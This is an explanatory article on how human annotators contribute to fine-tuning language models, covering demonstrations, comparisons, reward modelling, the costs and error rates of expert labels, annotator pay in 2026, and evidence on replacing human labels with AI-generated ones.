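# The Limits of Human Annotation for Fine-Tuning Language Models

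## What do human annotators contribute when a language model is fine-tuned?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Pretraining, usually the largest stage of building one, fits the model to an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Human annotators, whom much of the literature calls labelers, produce part of that material. They write answers for the model to imitate, compare answers that the model has generated, and grade answers or write the criteria for grading them.

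### Why a pretrained model continues text

During pretraining, the model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure marks questions as calling for answers. Goldberg (2023), in a note on why language models need reinforcement learning, writes that a pretrained model given a question may continue with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important. All of these follow questions in ordinary writing, so all are reasonable continuations.

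A pretrained model asked for the capital of France might respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, in an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI saw the same behaviour in GPT-3, which it was then selling to developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, whereas customers wanted it to perform the task they had typed in. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang.

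A pretrained model often already has the relevant knowledge. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governorship of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

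OpenAI described fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert accepts this description for light fine-tuning but doubts that it still fits the largest training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, spent about 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, against 2.8 million on pretraining its base model, and that share has grown since. Where the description holds, an annotator's answer mainly shows the model which existing ability to use, and does much less to teach it new facts.

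### Demonstrations

A demonstration is an answer that an annotator writes for the model to imitate. Training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the annotator's answer and *y*₁, *y*₂, … , *y*ₜ, … for its tokens. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the written answer:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})
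$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to a token given the prompt and the part of the answer already written. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 at the point where the annotator wrote it, that token adds 1.61 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count and the model does not learn to produce users' questions. Researchers also call the method behaviour cloning, their general name for learning by imitating a demonstrator's actions.

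The formula gives credit only for the annotator's exact wording, not for an equally good answer in other words. Goldberg finds this objection intuitive but not very convincing, since SFT works well in practice. The formula also has no term for truth, so a demonstration with a wrong date changes the parameters in the same way as one with the right date. The accuracy of the data therefore depends entirely on the people who write and check it.

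### Comparisons

In a comparison, the annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch, which is one of the advantages that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list for the approach. But a pile of wins and losses is not yet something a model can maximise. To turn it into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward *r* and the probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function σ of the difference:

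$$
P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}
$$

Answers with equal rewards have an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. A reward model is a second network, typically a language model altered to output a single number. Developers fit its parameters to make the observed winners as probable as possible under this formula. For a winner *y*_w and a loser *y*_l, the loss is −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)).

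A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Annotators can pick a winner from two false answers as readily as from two true ones, so a comparison alone doesn't show whether either answer is good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. The language model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters towards answers with high scores. In symbols, training maximises

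$$
\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)
$$

where the second term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The constant β sets how heavily the drift counts. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what annotators compared.

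Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train without a separate reward model. The optimal solution to the objective above has a known form, which can be rearranged to express the reward of an answer as β log(π_θ / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so the extra term cancels. This leaves an ordinary loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with no reinforcement-learning loop. Both methods use the same human comparisons, so a systematic mistake in those comparisons can reach the model through either method.

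### Grades and rubrics

Annotators can also judge an answer on its own, either by scoring it on a scale or by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it obeys a length limit. Unlike a comparison, a grade can show that every answer is poor. Annotators now also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an annotator or a model uses to grade an answer.

### InstructGPT

The classic example of annotation is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them partly by how well their judgements matched the researchers' own.

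| What the contractors supplied | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 13,000 training prompts | SFT |
| Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs | About 33,000 training prompts | Reward model |
| Grades from 1 to 7, plus yes-or-no labels | Outputs on test prompts | Evaluation |

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on the prompts that contractors wrote themselves. Ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36, so the rankings gave the reward model roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons to learn from. The reinforcement-learning stage then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

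Pairs of contractors who judged the same outputs agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues call this rate quite high given the difficulty of the task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. A separate group of contractors, who supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Reward models did about as well as people, predicting the choices of the contractors whose judgments they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

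This modest and rather noisy dataset had a large effect. Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. During the SFT stage, the model's loss on demonstrations it had not seen stopped improving after one pass through the data, but further passes, up to 16, still produced answers that people rated higher, which suggests that how well a model imitates demonstrations is only loosely related to the quality of its answers.

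These results mainly measure what contractors preferred, which the training had also optimised, rather than quality in general. The separate group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely been fitted to the preferences of 40 individuals, but those people came from the same two suppliers. The instructions also shaped the data. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, but OpenAI told them to reverse that order in the final evaluations.

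### How the work had changed by 2026

Models now write most of the routine demonstrations. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert says people are still needed for the hardest tasks, for establishing correct answers for tests, and, less certainly, for comparisons, which leading laboratories still guard as a competitive asset.

The demand for specialists has grown accordingly. The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) traces the change to a worry that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down in detail what a good one looks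 like.

Much of this work goes through intermediaries such as Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote prompts that a user might type, an ideal answer to each, and a list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes experts who consult colleagues in their field, draw up a rubric, and grade a model's answers against it. One of them, Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who taught at Stanford, draws on cases from her own practice. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* features Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa. Her team of 40 writes assignments based on fictional case files, which include interview notes, school records and a medical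 report, and a different team reviews the model's responses.

Experts are now asked to write clinical, legal and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then to correct its answer, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report. Such problems are becoming difficult to write. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk of the University of Leicester, who does this work for the data company Surge AI, devises problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour.

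### Ground truth, hallucination, abstention and calibration

Ground truth is the correct label for an item, where one exists. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has a ground truth, Canberra, but a request to write a poem about Canberra does not. A reward model learns from human approval, which Casper and colleagues stress can differ from ground truth.

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, such as the claim that Australia's capital is Sydney. Studies often measure something narrower. Ouyang and colleagues counted only invented information in tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text. On those tasks, they found it in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

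Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct.

Human annotation has three limits: good labels are expensive, some tasks have no single right answer, and annotators rarely know exactly what the model has already learned.

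## Why are good labels expensive?

Annotators sell their time, whereas developers need labels good enough to train on. The price of one usable label depends on how much time it takes and how much of the work survives checking:

$$
\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours} \times \text{number of annotators} + \text{review}}{\text{share of labels accepted}}
$$

Here "hours" means the time each annotator spends on one item, and "review" is the cost of having someone else check the result. Dividing by the share accepted spreads the cost of rejected labels over the accepted ones.

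Label prices can differ widely, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a crowd worker paid $15 an hour compares two short answers in five minutes. If nobody reviews the work and the developer keeps every comparison, each one costs $1.25. Suppose instead that two experts paid $110 an hour each spend three hours on a hard problem, a third reviews it for an hour at the same rate, and 70% of the results pass. The first two experts cost $660 and the review costs $110. Dividing the $770 total by 0.7 gives $1,100 per usable label, 880 times the price of the crowd comparison.

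| Part of the price | Crowd comparison | Expert task | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $15 | $110 | × 7.3 |
| Time per annotator | 5 minutes | 3 hours | × 36 |
| Annotators | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Review | None | $110 | × 1.17 |
| Share accepted | 100% | 70% | × 1.43 |

The experts' higher pay raises the cost only about sevenfold. Most of the difference comes from how long hard problems take. At $1,100 each, a set as large as InstructGPT's, with about 13,000 demonstrations, would cost about $14.3 million.

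Even the cheap comparison costs more if a developer wants some assurance that it is right. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a developer who hired two workers per item and kept only the items on which they agreed would pay $2.50 ÷ 0.726, or about $3.44, per item kept. This would also discard questions on which reasonable people differ, which may be the ones the model most needs to handle well.

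Reported prices broadly match these cases. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-annotated example and $0.67 for a comparison. For expert work, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering advanced scientific questions, and OpenAI then used their answers. One question asked for ways to test thousands of genetic variants linked to heart disease for under $50,000. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200 before any review, rejection or middleman's fee.

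### What annotators earn in 2026

Annotators' pay varies widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for people considering the work, gives an average of $31 an hour in early 2026 and a range from $12 to more than $200. According to Dagens PS, Mercor compiled that average from job sites and puts simple tasks at $12 to $25 an hour. For its own network, Mercor advertises $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers, $60 to $180 for finance specialists and $110 to $250 for physicians. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported in October 2026 that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers.

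Data labelers can earn much less than advertised. Dagens PS, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reports that a company promised Swedish-speaking labelers €26 an hour or more. Workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

Mercor's own figures for its average hourly pay differ. Mercor states an average contracted rate of $91 an hour on its front page. Dagens PS found $111 on the company's page for experts, and chief executive Brendan Foody told Fast Company, a business magazine, that the average was about $125. These figures may not measure the same thing, since an average over contracts can differ from an average over hours worked. Mercor also recruits by advertising high pay, so the larger figures warrant some caution.

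Sources agree more closely on the company's total spending. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article on a Malaysian news site, says that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, a figure also supplied by the company. That is about $133 per contractor per day, which at $91 to $111 an hour would pay for only eight to ten hours of work a week. Intermittent work is one likely reason for the low average. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose paid time on a leading laboratory's project fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

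In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's site claimed average pay of $86 an hour and payouts of about $2 million a day, so payouts had roughly doubled by August. Average hourly pay rose by 6% if the $91 figure is the right comparison, and by 29% if $111 is. Either way, most of the extra money paid for more hours of work.

AI companies pay more for an hour of annotation than the annotator receives. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, with the rest covering the company's operating costs and profit. At that share, a customer would pay $157 to $183 for an hour that earns the expert $110, and the illustrative $1,100 label would cost about $1,570 to $1,830. Bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at roughly $2 billion a year by June 2026. Foody says demand from AI laboratories is still three to four times what the company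 can supply.

### Why the price rises as models improve

A label is most useful where the model still fails, and a better model fails less often. Suppose an expert needs three hours, or $330, to draft a problem. If the model solves half of such problems, the expert must draft two on average to find one failure, which costs $660. If it solves 90%, the average cost is $3,300, and at 99% it is $33,000. Real experts spend less than this because they learn where a model is weak and abandon unpromising ideas early, but the cost still grows quickly as failures become rare.

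Humanity's Last Exam shows how much work filtering questions can waste. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the test, which has about 2,500 expert-written questions, in early 2025. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 succeeded and went on to human reviewers, who rejected more of them. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

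Annotators on commercial projects have seen the same decline in yield. In a feature for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza writes that any job lasts only until models can do the task. He interviewed a linguist who had steady work writing rubrics for questions that models could not answer. In late 2025, models began to answer even questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and the linguist's output fell from three or four accepted items a week to one at best before the project ended.

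Models still fail often in some fields. Mercor and Harvey, a legal AI company, have built a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks in 24 practice areas, graded on finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best score on Mercor's front page is 27.4%, so a lawyer can quickly find something a model gets wrong. Labels are expensive here because the work takes so long to read and check. A colleague could check one of InstructGPT's short demonstrations at a glance, but checking a legal memo means reading the contracts behind it and looking for any clause the model missed. A mistake on the first page can also make everything after it wrong.

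Old labels also become less useful, so developers have to keep buying new ones. Once a model gives a token in a demonstration a probability of 0.99, that token adds only 0.01 to the loss, and further training on it changes the model very little. Comparisons become less useful because a much better language model writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. A comparison between two clumsy essays from last year's model may do little to help the reward model judge two polished ones from this year's.

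None of this guarantees that annotators' pay will rise. Several of the people Dzieza interviewed said that rates fell and tasks got harder as a project went on. One project for Meta ended and reappeared as the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. Bianet's communications expert said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that annotators weren't paid for work that ran over. When annotators work unpaid, the customer's bill understates how much labour a label took. Shorter deadlines also leave less time to check an answer.

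### Errors in expert labels

Expert work contains errors even when a project invests heavily in checking it. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists who had doctorates or were studying for them. Six people worked on each question. One specialist wrote it, and a second in the same field answered it and suggested changes. The writer then revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Finally, three capable people from other fields tried it with full access to the web.

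The specialists who answered the questions agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. The figure rose to 74% when Rein and colleagues excluded clear mistakes that the specialists recognised after seeing the writer's explanation. The outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average but scored only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, and models overtook the specialists' 65% in 2024.

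Some of the remaining 26% may be sound questions that were too hard for the specialist who tried them, so the figure is not an error rate for the answer key. But relying on one expert's answer would still be risky. If a developer had asked a single specialist to label these questions and had no writer's key to compare against, about a third of the labels would have been wrong by the standard of that key. The developer would have had to pay more experts to find out which ones.

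Humanity's Last Exam was checked less thoroughly. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points). The exam's makers then commissioned a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two reviews used different standards, but even the lower estimate is high for an answer key written by specialists.

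One question in the audit asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not belong in a count of terrestrial matter. The exam's reviewers had instructions not to verify a full justification if it would take more than five minutes, so an answer that took longer to check could pass unverified.

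Time pressure is only part of the problem. Selecting questions that a model fails also selects wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the expert's key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of drafted questions have a wrong key and that the model never matches it. If the model solves half of the sound questions, about 10% of its apparent failures are errors in the key. That share rises to 34% if the model solves 90% of them, and to 84% if it solves 99%. The experts' error rate is the same in each case, but a better model fails fewer sound questions, so wrong keys make up more of the questions selected.

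This effect makes review more important as models improve, and reviewers need more time because the remaining questions are harder. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are tests, but companies use much the same process to collect training problems. A wrong answer key unfairly lowers a model's score when the problem is used in a test, and pushes the model towards the wrong answer when it is used in training.

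### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

An annotator on a deadline can take a shortcut by using AI to judge AI output. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and a company spokeswoman said that it had caught some doing so, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story. Mercor also makes a small percentage of applicants share their screens during its automated interview.

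No reliable figure exists for how often expert annotators use language models to do their work, and companies have reason not to advertise it. The best-known estimate comes from crowd workers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier trained to recognise generated text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and chatbots are especially good at summarising, so the estimate may not hold for a physician grading a diagnosis. But it does show that the practice was widespread in at least one part of the market within months of ChatGPT's release.

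Annotators who are paid by the task are tempted to have chatbots do the work, and shorter deadlines increase the temptation. A retail expert told Dzieza about a project that involved writing requests a model could not handle. The target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to write a request they could not answer, and had a third chatbot make the result sound more human.

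When annotators copy a chatbot's answers, the laboratory pays an expert's rate for synthetic labels that it could have produced itself for less than a cent each. It also loses the benefit of hiring several annotators. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 68% of the questions, and only about 6% of those shared answers are wrong. If both copy the same chatbot, and it is also wrong 20% of the time, they always agree, but 20% of their shared answers are wrong, more than three times the rate for independent annotators.

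Monitoring helps only to a degree. Software on a work computer cannot detect a phone lying next to it, and the retail expert turned the software off. Classifiers also make mistakes, which can cost honest annotators their pay. Dagens PS mentions an annotator who denied an accusation of cheating and said the company had closed the account with $3,000 of work unpaid.

### Labels compared with computing

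For small models, human labels cost thousands of times more than the training that uses them. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 grade-school maths examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The run took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. They report a cost of about $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, more than 17 times their figure.

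Their conclusion still holds after the correction. At $0.50 to $1.00, a human label costs roughly 2,900 to 5,700 times as much as training on one example. The $1,100 cost of an expert label, an illustrative figure, would cover training on more than six million examples.

The ratio is much smaller for large reasoning models, which learn by generating and scoring many attempts at each problem. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $294,000, enough to buy about 267 of the expert labels or 235,000 of the $1.25 comparisons. A leading laboratory can therefore spend heavily on both computing and annotation, and which costs more depends on how many expert labels it buys.

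When labels dominate the budget, the kind a developer buys matters a great deal. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, dividing totals of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best mixtures usually contained more comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

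Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, particularly in maths. One test question asked for the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, priced at $33 and $66. The pretrained model answered $200. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it produced several lines of repetitive algebra and no answer. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it worked step by step to the correct answer, $104. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the comparison method penalises the model for moving far from its original style, which contained little step-by-step reasoning. A few demonstrations first establish the step-by-step style, which the comparisons can then refine.

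These findings held across most of the price ratios in the study, which ranged from demonstrations costing ten times as much as comparisons to a fifth as much. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. But the maths labels came from GPT-4o, and the study included no task like writing a legal memo, so the right mixture of demonstrations and comparisons for expert work could be quite different.

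In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write the training datasets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the datasets would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training for most of the models, and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers should compensate the people who wrote the text.

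Kandpal and Raffel deliberately use low assumptions. At their rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. But a high replacement cost doesn't by itself establish what developers owe. They acknowledge the objection that a programmer who earns a promotion after reading a helpful blog post owes its author nothing. Replacement cost can also exceed what any buyer would pay. For three of the ten organisations they examined, the estimated cost of one training dataset exceeded a year's revenue.

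The estimate also covers mostly pretraining text, which people wrote for other purposes and developers largely took from the web for free, so it is a poor guide to the price of annotation. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, a 1,000-word answer would take 33 minutes and cost $2.14. But the people who answered scientific questions for OpenAI's models earned about $200 per question, because they had to work out what to write.

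## When can machine-made labels replace human ones?

Developers have two main substitutes for human annotation. A synthetic label is a training answer or judgement that comes from a model instead of a person. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A model can compare two answers for a cent or two, and running a program's tests costs even less, so developers have good reason to stop paying annotators wherever the results are good enough.

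### AI feedback, with people judging the results

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) tested whether a language model could replace human annotators in comparing answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a language model picks the better answer. The Google researchers used PaLM 2 Large to label the comparisons, then trained one copy of a much smaller model on its choices and another on human comparisons.

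Human raters then ranked the outputs. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of an SFT-only model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Both summarisers wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and correcting for length reduced their win rates to 59% and 61%. On a harmlessness test, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model.

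When comparing two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same one as the human annotator 78% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The comparison favors the model because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. The model also had a position bias: when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position again in 18% of pairs. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. To address this bias, the researchers asked for each judgment twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

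"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label costs $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices and a human label costs $0.67. But it compares models trained on equal numbers of AI and human labels, so it doesn't show what labels a developer should buy with a fixed budget.

### The same money spent on people or machines

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fixed the budget instead. They trained each of three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on either human or synthetic comparisons, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers followed by direct preference optimization. The tasks were helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

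The human data came from existing datasets and was priced at $1.30 per example. For the synthetic data, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the conversations and posts, with two candidate answers for each. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, then chose between the answers by majority vote over 32 attempts. The whole process cost $0.0102 per conversation and $0.0194 per summary pair, nearly all of it for the voting. For the full set of conversations, the writing cost about $16 and the judging about $1,053.

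| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

They also tested budgets of $200, $300 and $400. A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, judged each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

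The gains from synthetic data came mostly from the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness even fell, from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

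HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons by human annotators who followed written guidelines, barely improved the models at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best result from synthetic data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summaries, training on human data never worked as well as training on synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41%, but training on 230 human-labelled examples lowered it to 20%. Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to return to its starting win rate, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 53%.

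Training on a mixture of human and synthetic examples nearly always did worse than training on the better source alone. Synthetic examples are so cheap that spending 90% of a budget on human conversations and 10% on synthetic ones still buys about 14 synthetic examples for every human one, so the researchers tried splits from 95–5 to 99–1 on a $13,000 budget. With mixed training, Llama's summaries did worse than with either source alone, winning 52–56% of the time. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from combining human and AI labels. Both teams pooled the labels, and neither tried sending people only the pairs on which the AI judge's votes were split, which might use their time better.

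Training on one human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), made all three models perform worse than their untrained baselines. SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as better than another if it scored higher despite appearing later. Reddit users reward jokes as well as useful advice, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear gap in score didn't help. In 2023, Lee and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from SHP with either human or AI labels, so the comments themselves are probably part of the problem, not just the votes.

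### How far to trust the comparison

The human price is an estimate from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and it covers only their pay. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. Only a far larger error would reverse them, because each human comparison would have to cost four cents for 10,000 of them to cost $400. The synthetic price is also incomplete. It leaves out the cost of the human labels used to fine-tune the model that wrote the examples and the model that judged them.

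The scoring is a bigger worry. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and one agreed with the AI judge 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so their judgements are a weak check on the AI's.

The test also suited the synthetic data. For summaries, the model that labelled the training data and the model that scored the results had instructions with several of the same criteria and some of the same wording. The people who compared the human summaries followed different guidelines. The scoring instructions put conciseness ahead of coverage, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because the mixtures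 produced the shortest summaries and scored worse. For helpfulness, the researchers filtered the synthetic conversations to match the length of Anthropic's human dataset, which also supplied the test questions. The filtered conversations average about 180 tokens, while HelpSteer3's average 1,052. Some of the gap between human and synthetic data may therefore reflect how closely each resembled the test.

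The models were also small. A stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, and larger models might respond differently to both kinds of data.

### Do AI judges favour models trained on AI labels?

Models used as judges can be biased, especially towards models trained on answers the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then asked the three large models to judge the trained copies against one another.

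The leakage score measures how much better a student model does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both students in a pair. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias does not appear in every pair.

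The score dropped to 5.2% when the large models only compared the answers and did not write them. It was 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the teacher, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series in the same family. Banerjee and colleagues used a Llama model to write, a Qwen model to label and an OpenAI model to score, so this kind of leakage should be small in their results.

The bias seems to work largely through style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a simple classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later test. Maths questions showed the least leakage. But every student learned from AI-written answers, so Li and colleagues did not test whether AI judges as a group prefer AI-trained models to human-trained ones. Human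 ratings of the models from the fixed-budget experiment would help settle this.

Some of the self-preference reported in model judges is guesswork. Researchers often measure self-preference by how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one, but a judge that could not solve the problem may also be unable to grade it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the judge picked it over the better one. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

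Some models still showed a real bias toward their own answers. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of winning, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For training, though, the guessing may matter more than the bias, because it makes a judge least reliable on questions it can't answer itself. Those are often the questions where a developer most needs a good label.

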